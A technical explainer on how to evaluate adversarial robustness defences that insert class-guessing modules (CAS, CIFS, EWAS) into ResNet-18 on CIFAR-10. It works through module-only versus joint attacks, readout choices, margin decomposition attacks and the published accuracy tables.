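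Goodfellow's report also recommends combining the results of several attacks by taking the worst result for each image before averaging, a procedure called attack bundling. Suppose one attack fools the model only on the first of two test images, and another fools it only on the second. The model's error rate is 50% under either attack, so a table that lists the worst attack shows 50%. But an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image succeeds on both. With n images and n attacks that each succeed on a different image, the error rate under the worst single attack is 1/n, while the true error rate is 100%. Carlini and colleagues likewise recommend reporting success per example.

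Yan and colleagues run each attack with seven values of β_atk and report the lowest accuracy. Hu and colleagues similarly choose the lowest of their averages. Counting an image as broken if any of the same perturbations succeeds against it would lower these figures or leave them unchanged, and would require no further attacks. The readout must stay fixed. If an evaluator counted an image as broken whenever either output was wrong, the result would no longer be a bound on R_F, because the final prediction might always be correct for some of those images.

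### When one accuracy limits the other

A module's robustness could still be evidence about the network's if the two outputs depended on each other in a known way. The two conditions below follow from the definitions of R_A and R_F alone and are not published results about CAS or CIFS.

**If a correct guess by the module always means a correct final prediction, R_F is at least R_A.** For any image that counts towards R_A, the module's guess is correct under every permitted perturbation. So is the final prediction, which means the image also counts towards R_F.

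**If a wrong guess always means a wrong final prediction, R_F is at most R_A.** If an image doesn't count towards R_A, some permitted perturbation makes the module's guess wrong. The same perturbation makes the final prediction wrong, so the image doesn't count towards R_F either.

In both cases, "always" means for every permitted perturbation of every test image, not only those an attack found. One perturbed image can refute either condition, but no number of tested images can prove it. If both conditions hold, R_A and R_F are equal, and every attack gives the same accuracy at both readouts.

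The conditions aren't equally useful to an evaluator who only has attacks. Suppose a module-only attack leaves the module's guess correct on 50% of images, so R_A is at most 50%. If a wrong guess always means a wrong final prediction, R_F is at most R_A, so the attack also shows that the whole network's R_F is at most 50%. If we know only that a correct guess always means a correct final prediction, R_F is at least R_A, but R_A may be anywhere from 0 to 50%, so R_F could still be zero. R_F could be zero even if the module's guess had stayed correct on 90% of images. To show that the network is robust, the evaluator would need a lower bound on R_A, which only verification can supply.

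When a condition fails, the corresponding inequality can fail completely. This can happen in the cat and truck network from the CAS example, with a test set of one cat picture. The ear channel averages 1.5 and the shadow channel 1.0, and the attacker can change only the wheel channel. The module predicts cat as long as the wheel average stays below 1.25.

First, suppose the attacker can raise the wheel average to 1.2 at most, and the final layer gives wheels a weight of 7 for truck instead of 1. The module always guesses cat, so R_A is 100%. At a wheel average of 1.2, the module's cat column reduces the wheel channel to 0.24. Truck then scores 7 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 1.72, while cat scores 1.60, so the final prediction is wrong and R_F is zero. The module applied the right multipliers, but the final layer was too sensitive to the remaining wheel signal.

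Now suppose the attacker can raise the wheel average to 1.4, and the final layer keeps its original weights, except that the weight on ears for cat is now 6. At 1.4 the module guesses truck, so R_A is zero. The final layer still scores cat at 2.00 and truck at 1.48. For wheel averages below 1.25, where the module guesses cat, cat's final score leads by an even larger margin. No permitted perturbation changes the final prediction, so R_F is 100%.

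### Net and gross rescue

Real networks probably fall between these extremes, with later layers correcting some of the module's mistakes and adding some of their own. Suppose a module-only attack on 100 images fools the module on 50. The later layers still produce a correct final prediction for 10 of those images, but they produce a wrong one for 4 of the 50 that the module guessed correctly.

| | Final prediction correct | Final prediction wrong | Total |
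|---|---|---|---|
| Module's guess correct | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Module's guess wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The accuracy is 50% at the module and 56% at the final prediction. In general,

final accuracy = module accuracy + share rescued − share spoiled

Someone who sees only the two accuracies knows that 6 more images were rescued than spoiled, but not how many there were of each. There could be 6 rescued and none spoiled, 10 and 4, or 50 and 44. The rescue rate among images with a wrong guess could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 100%. In the first case, the later layers follow the module closely and occasionally correct it. In the last, they correct all 50 of its wrong guesses but spoil 44 of its 50 right ones. Equal accuracies at both readouts would be just as ambiguous, since 10 rescued and 10 spoiled images give the same zero difference as none of either.

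Yan and colleagues interpret a gap of about six points for CIFS as the share of attacked images that fool the module but still receive a correct final prediction. That share is at least as large as the gap, and the two are equal only if the later layers never turn a correct prediction by the module into a wrong final one.

Even that reading requires both accuracies to come from the same perturbed images. PGD starts from a random point, so two runs with the same settings can produce different perturbations, and a difference between their accuracies may partly reflect the attacks. To fill in the four cells, the evaluator has to save one perturbed copy of each image, run the network on it once and record whether each output is correct. This needs no extra attack, since one pass produces both predictions. It also helps to record which images each output misclassifies without any perturbation.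 Otherwise, when the module always gets an image wrong and the final layer always gets it right, the later layers will seem to have corrected an error caused by the attack. The transfer measurements in *NEO-KD* avoid this problem by leaving out images that any exit misclassifies before the attack.

A rescue also applies only to the perturbation tested. The attack on the 10 rescued images did not target the final prediction, and a different perturbation might make both outputs wrong. The result of 56% against 50% therefore doesn't show that R_F is higher than R_A. Suppose the evaluator now attacks the final loss on the same 100 images, and 48 final predictions remain correct. If the module-only attack had already changed the final prediction on 4 of those 48 images, only 44 have survived both attacks, so R_F is at most 44%. That is 12 points below the result of the module-only attack and 4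 points below the result of the final-loss attack alone.

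## The argument from a module-only attack

Bai and colleagues answer the worry about the module's mistakes by observing that a CAS module close to the end of the network "can learn to make very similar predictions with the final layer". They also run an experiment in which they attack the module alone.

### The experiment

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three methods: plain adversarial training (AT), TRADES and MART. For each method they compared a network without CAS to one with it. They attacked the final layer of the network without CAS, since it has no other output. On the CAS network they attacked only the module's cross-entropy loss. These are the accuracies in per cent:

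| Network | Output attacked | No attack | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Final layer | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | 48.97 |
| AT+CAS | Module | 84.95 | 61.40 | 47.99 | 57.79 |
| TRADES | Final layer | 83.50 | 63.68 | 52.80 | 50.90 |
| TRADES+CAS | Module | 83.84 | 64.31 | 54.11 | 64.01 |
| MART | Final layer | 82.16 | 63.91 | 52.67 | 49.44 |
| MART+CAS | Module | 84.89 | 65.14 | 54.48 | 66.92 |

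The CAS network scores higher in every comparison. Under PGD-20, it leads by 1.49 points for AT, 1.31 for TRADES and 1.81 for MART. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it leads by 8.82, 13.11 and 17.48 points respectively. Bai and colleagues conclude that the module is "robust by itself, leading to both higher natural accuracy and adversarial robustness" (natural accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images).

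The PGD-20 leads are small enough that the choice of when to stop training matters. Robust accuracy often falls late in adversarial training. The AT network scores 46.50% at the end of training but 52.01% at its best checkpoint, a difference more than three times the module's lead over AT at the end of training. CAS also leads at the best checkpoint when the attack uses the joint loss, but Bai and colleagues give no module-only figures for that checkpoint.

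### Which prediction they counted

Bai and colleagues state which output they attacked but not which output they then used to measure accuracy. Without an attack, the same network read at the same output should always get the same score. In their main results, the final predictions of the three CAS networks are correct on 86.79%, 85.83% and 86.95% of clean images. The module-only table has 84.95%, 83.84% and 84.89%, about two points lower each time. The most likely explanation is that the table reports the accuracy of the module's own predictions.

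This is an inference, since the table could instead come from separately trained networks. But retraining would then have had to lower the clean accuracy by almost the same amount three times. The baseline figures are also identical in both tables, so at least the baseline networks appear to be the same.

If the inference is right, the attacked accuracies are upper bounds on how often the module can guess correctly, but they don't bound the robust accuracy of the final prediction. If it is wrong and the table reports final predictions, the figures bound the network's robust accuracy but don't measure how often the module guesses correctly, so the claim that the module is robust by itself would need different evidence.

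### The argument in steps

Bai and colleagues don't spell out how a robust module settles the worry about its mistakes. The argument seems to need three premises and a conclusion:

1. The module resists attack at least as well as an ordinary adversarially trained classifier.
2. The attack was close to the strongest possible, so the module's measured accuracy is close to its true robust accuracy.
3. A module deep in the network predicts much as the final layer does.
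4. The module's errors therefore add no weakness that the network would not have had anyway.

### Whether the module is what resists

The accuracies in Bai and colleagues' main results are identical to those they report for a single module after the last block of ResNet-18, so the module is probably there in this test too. Only the averaging and the final linear layer follow that block, and the module consists of the same two steps. The experiment therefore compares two classifiers of the same form, each turning 512 averages into ten scores. They have different weights and sit on backbones that were trained differently.

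Nearly all the computation behind the module's prediction happens in the backbone. The module contributes 5,120 weights, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million. Training on their combined loss also adapts the backbone to the module. A linear layer that receives robust features will look robust. The result is therefore evidence about the backbone and module together, so the phrase "by itself" overstates it.

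To isolate the module, an evaluator would have to keep the backbone fixed. One way is to compare the module with the final layer of the same CAS network on the same attacked images. Another is to freeze the backbone of the AT network, train a new linear classifier on its channel averages and attack that classifier. Bai and colleagues report neither comparison.

The attack also bypasses the step that is supposed to provide the defence, because CAS multiplies the channels only after the module has made its guess. Replacing the multipliers in the finished network with random numbers would not change the module's guesses or its accuracy of 47.99% under PGD-20, but it would probably make the final predictions useless.

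### Whether the attack was strong enough

The Carlini–Wagner figures mostly reflect a weak search, although they look like the best evidence for the module. The margin loss that the attack maximises is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, so a search that always found the maximum would succeed on every image where PGD-20 succeeds. On AT+CAS, PGD-20 succeeds on 52.01% of images and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 42.21%, so the Carlini–Wagner attack must have missed a successful perturbation on at least 9.80% of images. It must have missed one on at least 9.90% for TRADES+CAS and 12.44% for MART+CAS. On MART+CAS, the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds on fewer images than single-step FGSM.

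The networks without CAS don't show this pattern. On those networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack is 2.47 points weaker than PGD-20 for AT, but stronger for TRADES and MART. Because every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, the fairest comparison uses the lowest accuracy in each row of the table. The CAS module then leads by 1.49 points for AT, 3.21 for TRADES and 5.04 for MART, much less than under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

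Margin-based attacks also miss adversarial examples when run on the whole network. Bai and colleagues used NAttack, a black-box attack with a similar margin objective, on 1,000 images. It reduced the accuracy of the AT network to 45.05% but left AT+CAS at 83.32%. PGD-20 on the joint loss reduces AT+CAS to 48.88%, so NAttack must have missed adversarial examples for roughly a third of the images.

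Bai and colleagues attribute the high scores to CAS training, which they say widens the margins between classes and so hinders an attack that works on the margin. This may well explain why the search fails, but it doesn't make the network more robust on images where another search succeeds. They also acknowledge that large margins may cause a known problem with the gradient of the margin loss, and they test for it in an appendix.

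### The Margin Decomposition attack

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Jiang, Weng and colleagues, 2020) describes that problem. The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one that raises the largest wrong-class logit and one that lowers the true-class logit. At a given pixel they can point in opposite directions, and the attack then moves in the direction of the larger part. The gradients are imbalanced when one part dominates and leads the attack in a poor direction.

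The illustration has a single input value, which starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. Near the start, increasing the input steeply lowers the true class's logit, so the full margin loss leads the attack to +2, where the classifier is still correct. The classifier makes a mistake at −2, and the gradient of the wrong class's logit alone points toward that value.

The Margin Decomposition (MD) attack therefore optimises the two parts separately before combining them. By default it runs twice, for 40 steps each time. In one run the first 20 steps only lower the true logit, and in the other they only raise the largest wrong logit. The last 20 steps of both runs maximise the full margin. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the early step size is 16/255, enough to move a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other, and the later step size is 2/255. The attack keeps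 the perturbation with the highest loss.

Jiang and colleagues tested twelve defences on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of plain adversarial training barely changed, from 45.94% under PGD to 45.64% under MD. Adv-Interp, a defence that also smooths the training labels, fell from 72.48% to 45.33%. A version of MD that tries each wrong class in turn lowered the accuracy of six of the twelve by at least 9 points compared with PGD.

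Bai and colleagues ran MD on ResNet-18 with its default settings and obtained these accuracies:

| Training method | Without CAS, final layer attacked | With CAS, module attacked | With CAS, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 43.35% | 46.27% | 49.56% |
| TRADES | 48.47% | 53.51% | 55.53% |
| MART | 46.99% | 49.89% | 55.75% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that CAS is robust against MD, and the CAS networks do outperform the baselines by at least 2.90 points. But attacking the module alone reduces accuracy more than attacking both outputs does, by 3.29 points for AT, 2.02 for TRADES and 5.86 for MART. The conclusion to draw from this depends on the readout, which they again do not state.

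- **Both columns read the final prediction.** Ignoring the final loss is then the better way to defeat the whole network, and the joint attack overstates its robustness. The robust accuracy of AT+CAS is at most 46.27%, not 49.56%.
- **Both columns read the module's guess.** It is then unsurprising that the attack aimed only at the module does more damage there, and the table contains no information about the final prediction.
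- **The module-only column reads the module and the joint column reads the final prediction.** The module is then wrong more often under its own attack than the network is under the joint attack. The final layer may be correcting some of the module's mistakes, or the joint attack may simply be weaker.

Some evidence suggests that the joint version of MD was weak. It leaves AT+CAS at 49.56% and MART+CAS at 55.75%, whereas ordinary PGD-20 on the joint loss leaves them at 48.88% and 54.37%. MD uses two runs of 40 steps, so it should not do worse than a 20-step attack. One possible reason is that the joint loss is a sum of two terms, so its gradient can suffer from the same kind of imbalance. The final loss may dominate and steer the attack away from pixel changes that would fool the module. The result also fits a later re-test by Yan and colleagues, in which CAS failed against attacks that concentrated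 on the module.

If the module-only column measures the module's accuracy, the MD results also show how much the original experiment missed. The module's accuracy falls from 47.99% under PGD-20 to 46.27% under MD for AT, from 54.11% to 53.51% for TRADES and from 54.48% to 49.89% for MART. These falls are smaller than those of the baselines, which counts in favour of CAS. However, accuracy under MD is 11.52 points lower than under the Carlini–Wagner attack on AT+CAS and 17.03 points lower on MART+CAS. On the networks without CAS, the difference is at most 5.62 points. Imbalanced gradients in the module would produce this pattern, although MD's restarts and larger steps may account for some of it.

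PGD-20 was therefore not close to the strongest possible attack on MART+CAS. It may have been closer for AT and TRADES, but no lower bound exists to confirm this.

### What close agreement would imply

Bai and colleagues do not report how often the module and the final layer agree. If the clean accuracies in the module-only table are the module's, the two outputs must disagree on at least 1.84% of clean images for AT, 1.99% for TRADES and 2.06% for MART. Even close agreement on clean images would be weak evidence of agreement on attacked ones, because an attacker can search for perturbations that make the outputs differ.

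If the module's predictions closely match the network's final predictions, even under attack, the module-only experiment is a reasonable test of the whole network. But PGD-20 makes the AT+CAS module misclassify 52.01% of images, and the final prediction would then be wrong on nearly all of those too.

Yan and colleagues seem to have found this situation in a version of CIFS that uses only the top guess. Under a module-only attack, its accuracy was 47.24% at both the module and the final prediction. The joint attack also gave 47.24% at the final prediction. They concluded that an attacker "only needs to focus on the CIFS's raw predictions" to break the model. Bai and colleagues present similarity between the module's predictions and the final ones as a reason not to worry about the module, but here it makes the network easier to attack.

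If the module's and the network's outputs often disagree under attack, the final layer has more opportunity to correct the module, but the module's accuracy is then weak evidence of the network's. The argument therefore requires close agreement, which leaves the final layer almost no opportunity to correct mistakes.

### Whether the errors add a weakness

Close agreement still wouldn't show that the module's errors are harmless. Two outputs can agree because the same damaged features cause both errors, or because the module's wrong prediction changes the features and so causes the final layer's error. In the cat and truck example, the module and the final layer both output "truck", but the final layer would have output "cat" if the module had not multiplied the channels. An evaluator who recorded only the agreement would miss that the module had caused the error.

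The comparison with ordinary AT can't settle this either, because the module can be as hard to fool as an ordinary classifier and still give the attacker an additional way to change the answer. Suppose an attack on 100 images fools the module on 52 of them, and each wrong guess produces a wrong final prediction. Suppose also that a different perturbation fools the final layer on 10 of the remaining 48 while the module's guess stays correct. The network's robust accuracy is then at most 38%, although the module's accuracy of 48% is higher than the AT network's 46.50%.

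### Attacks on both outputs and larger perturbations

Besides the module-only experiment, Bai and colleagues report attacks on the joint loss as their main results. These attacks address the objection that a robust module may be part of a fragile network. Under PGD-20, CAS raises accuracy from 46.50% to 48.88% for AT, from 52.80% to 55.99% for TRADES and from 52.67% to 54.37% for MART. The clean accuracies in the same table are the higher ones, so these figures appear to measure the final prediction. They are better evidence for the defence than the module-only figures. However, Yan and colleagues note that the attacker gives the module's loss the same weight as the designers used in training, and the MD results suggest that a different weight could do more damage.

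Another reply concerns gradient masking. Bai and colleagues ran PGD-20 with five perturbation limits:

| Perturbation limit | AT+CAS | TRADES+CAS | MART+CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.15% | 80.09% | 81.01% |
| 4/255 | 70.26% | 72.69% | 73.56% |
| 8/255 | 48.88% | 55.99% | 54.37% |
| 16/255 | 16.64% | 27.94% | 20.49% |
| 32/255 | 2.48% | 5.10% | 2.19% |

They argue that the falling accuracy "proves" that obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking, do not explain CAS's robustness. If the gradients were useless, a larger perturbation limit would not help PGD much. The figures for 8/255 match the joint-loss results, so this test also appears to concern the whole network rather than the module.

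The falling accuracy shows that the gradients have not failed completely, but they could still mislead an attack limited to small changes. The paper that introduced MD, which shares an author with the CAS paper, contains counterexamples. Jiang and colleagues applied five standard checks for obfuscated gradients to four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, and all four passed. PGD succeeded on 100% of images when it could change the pixels without restriction. At a limit of 8/255, however, PGD left their accuracies between 59.86% and 72.48%, while the version of MD that tries every wrong class reduced them to between 35.25% and 37.59%.

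Accuracy can fall as the perturbation limit rises even when the attack is poor, because a poor attack may only need a larger perturbation than a good one. If PGD-20 needed perturbations twice as large as necessary on AT+CAS, a better attack would reduce the accuracy at 8/255 to about 16.64%, the accuracy under PGD-20 at 16/255. Bai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack and found no gap that large, but the curve alone could not have ruled one out.

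## When the module's errors reach the final prediction

Bai and colleagues gave only one accuracy for each attack on CAS, so their figures can't show how often a wrong guess by the module becomes a wrong final prediction. Yan and colleagues measured both outputs for CIFS. They attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-20 and varied the attack target and the readout separately. They also varied k, the number of top-ranked classes from which CIFS builds its mask. These are the accuracies in per cent:

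| Network | No attack, final prediction | Module attacked, module's guess | Module attacked, final prediction | Joint attack, final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CIFS | 84.56 | – | – | 46.62 |
| CIFS, k = 1 | 87.63 | 47.24 | 47.24 | 47.24 |
| CIFS, k = 2 | 83.86 | 48.72 | 54.96 | 51.23 |
| CIFS, k = 3 | 83.49 | 47.59 | 55.39 | 49.91 |

The network without CIFS has a single output, so its 46.62% comes from an ordinary attack on the final layer.

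### Errors that pass through and errors that don't

With k = 1, the module and the final prediction have the same accuracy under attack. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that an image that fools the module always gets a wrong final prediction. With k = 2, the final prediction's accuracy is 6.24 points higher than the module's. The attack fooled the module on 51.28% of images, so if both accuracies come from the same perturbed images, about 12% of those that fooled the module still got a correct final prediction. The share is higher if the later layers also turned some of the module's correct predictions into wrong ones. With k = 3, the gap is 7.80 points, or about 15% of the images that fooled the module.

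The tie at k = 1 suggests that the two outputs fail on the same images. They could also tie if each got right an equal number of images that the other got wrong, but that would be quite a coincidence, so failing on the same images is the more likely explanation. The matching figure for the joint attack adds less support than it seems to, because it is the lowest accuracy over a range of attack weights that includes attacks on the modules alone. If a module-only attack was the strongest, the last two figures in the row are the same measurement.

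The way CIFS is trained may explain why the module and the final prediction tend to be wrong together. With k = 1, every training mask comes from the true class alone, as in CAS, so the later layers can learn to rely on the mask more than on the image. At test time they would then mostly repeat the module's prediction, right or wrong. With k = 2, the mask comes from the true class and one other, without showing which is the true one, so the later layers have to use the image to choose between them. Yan and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the accuracies on clean images. The network with k = 1 does best on these images, where the module is usually right, but under attack it gains only 0.62 points over the network without CIFS.

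Kulkarni and Weng found that errors pass through in much the same way when the network supplies its own guess. They tested a WideResNet with nine attacks and counted an image as broken if any of them succeeded. The undefended network scored 56.12%. Masking the neurons according to the first guess, without adding noise to the image, raised accuracy under AutoAttack alone from 56.17% to 59.00%, but accuracy over all nine attacks stayed at 56.12%. Six of the nine search for perturbations that fool the original network, whose answer is the first guess, and the masked run made no net correction to the resulting errors. When Kulkarni and Weng also added noise to the first run, accuracy over the nine attacks rose to 57.46% or 57.88%, depending on how they ranked the neurons. Noise without masking gave 56.14%, so the gain needed both the mask and a guess that was harder to corrupt.

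### Attacking one module or both

The CIFS network in these tests has two modules, one in each of the last two blocks, so an attack on "the module" could mean an attack on either or both. Yan and colleagues report the cases separately for k = 2. These are the accuracies of the final prediction, in per cent:

| Attack target | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 52.64 | 51.32 | 49.94 |
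| First module only | 54.96 | 53.83 | 52.82 |
| Second module only | 52.30 | 50.92 | 50.03 |
| Both modules | 51.45 | 51.08 | 48.82 |
| Final layer and both modules, strongest weight | 51.23 | 50.16 | 48.70 |

The 54.96% accuracy, which seemed to show that later layers repair the module's mistakes, comes from an attack on the first module only. When the attack targets both modules, accuracy falls to 51.45%, almost as low as under the joint attack. PGD-100 gives the same pattern, with 52.82% for the first module alone and 48.82% for both.

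When the attacker targets both modules, 3.51 of the 6.24 points of apparent repair therefore disappear, leaving 2.73. If the probe were wrong as often under this attack as under the original one, those 2.73 points would be about 5% of its errors. It would probably be wrong a little less often, because an attack on two targets can concentrate less on each, and in that case the net repair would be even smaller.

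The second module probably does part of the repair. If "first" means nearer the input, the second module receives the features that the first has adjusted and makes a new prediction from them. An attack on the first module isn't designed to mislead the second, which can then select a better mask. Yan and colleagues don't say which end they count from, and in another experiment they number the blocks from the output. Their results suggest that they count from the input here, because an attack on the second module does nearly the same damage as an attack on the final layer, as we'd expect if the two are next to each other.

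Yan and colleagues' results suggest that attacking a network with k = 2 takes only a short search for a loss function, although they conclude that the attacker "has to exhaustively search for an adaptive loss function" and that this makes the network safer. They tried attack weights of 0.1, 1, 2, 10, 100 and infinity against both modules, and PGD-20 left accuracy between 51.23% and 51.45% every time. An attacker who picked one of these weights at random would fool the network on at most 22 fewer images in 10,000 than one who tried them all. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack and PGD-100, the choice of weight also changes accuracy by less than one point.

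The second class still helps against attack. Under the strongest PGD-20 attack, the network with k = 2 is 3.99 points more accurate than the one with k = 1, though it is 3.77 points less accurate on clean images. But the results above leave much less evidence that later layers can correct a wrong guess when the attacker targets every module.

### Why the second class helps

CIFS adds the scores of the top-k classes before it computes the relevances, so the order of those classes makes no difference to the mask. Suppose the probe is a linear layer and there are three channels, for whiskers, muzzles and fur. The weights for cat are 2, −1 and 1, and the weights for dog are −1, 2 and 1. With the softmax function that Yan and colleagues chose, the multipliers are:

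| Classes in the mask | Whiskers | Muzzle | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Cat only | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Dog and cat, in either order | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

If the picture shows a cat and the probe guesses dog, a network with k = 1 removes almost all of the whiskers. With k = 2 and cat in second place, the network keeps as much of the whiskers as of the muzzle, exactly as if the probe had ranked cat first and dog second. The attacker's changes to the features still reach the later layers, but the wrong guess hasn't added to them. Yan and colleagues describe the later layers as "purifying" the features here, but for many of the images, the probe's mistake may never have reached the features.

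How often this happens depends on how often the true class comes second. Yan and colleagues checked this on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 without CIFS:

| Rank of the true class | Under FGSM | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.11% | 46.62% |
| In the top two | 76.22% | 71.71% |
| In the top three | 85.20% | 81.60% |

If the probe ranks classes in the same order as this network's final layer, then under PGD-20 a mask built from one class leaves out the true class for 53.38% of images, and a mask built from two classes leaves it out for 28.29%.

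The attacks behind those percentages were not designed to push the true class below second place. PGD-20 here raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the true class's probability, not its rank. An attacker who knew that CIFS used the top two classes could instead maximise the second-highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, which is positive exactly when the true class has dropped out of the top two. Yan and colleagues report no attack with this objective, so 71.71% is an upper bound that such an attack might lower considerably.

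Their other argument for k = 2 is that the wrong class usually resembles the right one. They rely on *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), in which Tian, Kuang and colleagues counted which classes an adversarially trained network confused under attack. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and most of the errors stayed within one group, such as mistaking a cat for a dog. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports the same pattern for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD-20, where attacks that had to turn an animal into a vehicle, or the reverse, almost never succeeded. Even the wrong class in a top-2 mask will therefore tend to bring in some channels that are useful for the right one.

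Kulkarni and Weng measured how successful attacks changed the features in five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On average, activity fell by 33% in the neurons most important to the true class, rose by 33% in those most important to the wrongly predicted class, and changed by less than 1% in those of the remaining classes. A mask built only from the wrong class therefore keeps the neurons that the attack has strengthened and discards those it has weakened.

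The results for single classes only weakly support the idea that k = 2 mainly corrected confusion between similar classes. If it did, the classes most affected by that confusion should gain the most. CIFS raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 16.7% to 22.3% for cats, a gain of 5.6 points, compared with an average gain of 4.61 points over all ten classes. But deer, another class that the network often gets wrong, gained only 3.3 points.

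### Why not use more classes

With k = 3 the mask includes the true class more often, yet accuracy under the joint attack drops from 51.23% to 49.91%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to noise from the additional classes. Each class added to the mask makes it depend less on the probe's guess. If k were 10, a linear probe would add up the weights for all ten classes and produce the same mask for every image, so its guess could neither harm nor help. The best k has to balance the harm from wrong guesses against the help from right ones. For CIFAR-10 the best of the three values was 2. A dataset with 100 classes, many of them alike, might need a different one.

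An evaluator who relied on the module-only attack would have chosen the wrong k. Under that attack, the final prediction scores 55.39% with k = 3 and 54.96% with k = 2, so k = 3 looks slightly better. Under the joint attack, k = 2 is ahead by 1.32 points.

### Where the module sits

A module can do harm without any attacker if it has to guess too early. Bai and colleagues inserted CAS after different blocks of ResNet-18, whose four blocks run from the input side to the output side:

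| Position of CAS | No attack | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CAS | 84.27% | 60.46% | 46.50% | 48.97% |
| Block 2 | 71.89% | 49.69% | 40.26% | 46.46% |
| Block 3 | 83.05% | 59.20% | 47.84% | 48.19% |
| Block 4 | 86.79% | 61.23% | 48.88% | 53.33% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 83.77% | 58.32% | 48.27% | 54.62% |

At block 2, CAS lowers the network's accuracy on unaltered images by 12.38 points. Bai and colleagues explain that estimates of each channel's importance may be inaccurate in shallow layers. Channels at that depth respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so a single linear layer working from their averages will often predict the wrong class. More layers follow block 2 than follow deeper blocks, but they evidently don't correct enough of these errors, and training with the true label does little to teach them to.

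The module's own training loss may also cause part of the drop in accuracy. It pushes the first two blocks to produce features that a linear layer can classify, and the later blocks may need different features. The module's clean accuracy at block 2 would help to separate the two effects, but Bai and colleagues don't report it. If it were close to 72%, the later layers would probably be reproducing the module's prediction.

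CIFS also works best near the output, and it gains more from a pair of modules than CAS does. Yan and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD-20 at 46.62% for the plain network, 48.45% with a module in the last block only, 47.22% with one in the block before, and 51.23% with both, a gain of 4.61 points. In CAS, adding a module at block 3 to the one at block 4 lowers accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.61 points. One reason may be that a wrong mask in CAS serves a single class, so an early mistake leaves the next module little information about the true class, whereas CIFS often keeps the true class's channels.

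A stronger probe can partly make up for an early position. When Yan and colleagues replaced the two-layer probe in the second-last block with a linear one, clean accuracy fell from 83.86% to 81.52%, but accuracy under PGD-20 hardly changed (51.23% to 51.32%). The two-layer probe seems to prevent mistakes on ordinary images but not those caused by an attacker.

*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) introduces EWAS, a successor to CAS that gives every position in every channel its own multiplier. Like CAS, it takes all the multipliers from the weights for the module's top predicted class. EWAS also worked best with one module at the start of the last block. Its designers suggest that early features contain too little information about the class, and that the attacker's disturbance is still too small there for the module to detect.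 Kulkarni and Weng, who add no classifier, likewise found that masking shallower layers greatly reduced clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy too.

### Training the module too little or too much

The weight β on the module's loss in training decides how much effort goes into making its guesses reliable. Yan and colleagues trained CIFS networks with five values:

| Training weight β | Share of the loss on the final prediction | No attack | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
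|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 75.22% | 48.10% | 46.28% |
| 1 | 50% | 82.34% | 50.50% | 48.35% |
| 2 | 33% | 83.86% | 51.23% | 48.74% |
| 10 | 9% | 82.97% | 49.34% | 47.10% |
| 100 | 1% | 75.41% | 45.00% | 43.12% |

According to Yan and colleagues, CIFS often selects the wrong channels when β = 0.1 because the probes get so little training. Clean accuracy is 9.34 points lower than without CIFS, even though nearly all the training effort goes into the final prediction. When β = 100, the probes get almost all the training and the final layer gets very little, and clean accuracy falls by about the same amount.

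Under the PGD-20 attack, the network with β = 0.1 still beats the plain network by 1.48 points, while the one with β = 100 falls 1.62 points below it. A well-trained module helps little if the layers after it can't use its features to make a correct prediction.

CIFS can also reduce robustness, depending on the adversarial training method. With TRADES, adding CIFS raised clean accuracy from 83.96% to 85.20% but lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.83% to 43.65%. Yan and colleagues do not explain this result. If they applied TRADES to the probes as Bai and colleagues did for CAS, the probes learned the true class directly only from clean images, which would fit a module that predicts the class well on clean images but poorly under attack.

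Bai and colleagues tried values of β up to 20 for CAS and found that larger values generally made the network more robust. But the improvement was largest under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which often misses adversarial examples on CAS networks.

EWAS appears to need the opposite setting. On CIFAR-10, *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* reports 64.84% accuracy under PGD-20 with a training weight of 0.01 and 47.45% with a weight of 1. With a weight of 2, training failed and accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training failed with the weight of 0.01 instead.

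The high figure at 0.01 should be read with caution. The same network scores 82.35% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, 2.38 points below its clean accuracy, and 20 steps of PGD lower accuracy barely more than one step of FGSM, which leaves it at 65.78%. Both results suggest that the attacks stopped making progress. If the attacks gave the module's loss the same weight as training did, an attack at 0.01 put almost no weight on that loss, and accuracy may fall at higher weights because the attack starts to target the module. To separate the effects of training and attack, an evaluator would have to train with one weight and attack with many, as Yan and colleagues did for the CIFS network with β = 2.

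## Attacking the module to defeat the whole network

Yan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with CAS on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker choose how much weight to give the module's loss. Their version has two CAS modules. They measured accuracy at the final prediction, which is correct on 86.73% of unaltered images. These are the accuracies under attack, in per cent:

| Attack target | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | PGD-100 |
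|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only (weight 0) | 83.17 | 88.45 | 88.52 | 88.24 |
| Final layer and modules, weight 0.1 | 58.61 | 61.36 | 85.51 | 62.40 |
| Final layer and modules, weight 1 | 56.36 | 52.86 | 62.34 | 56.02 |
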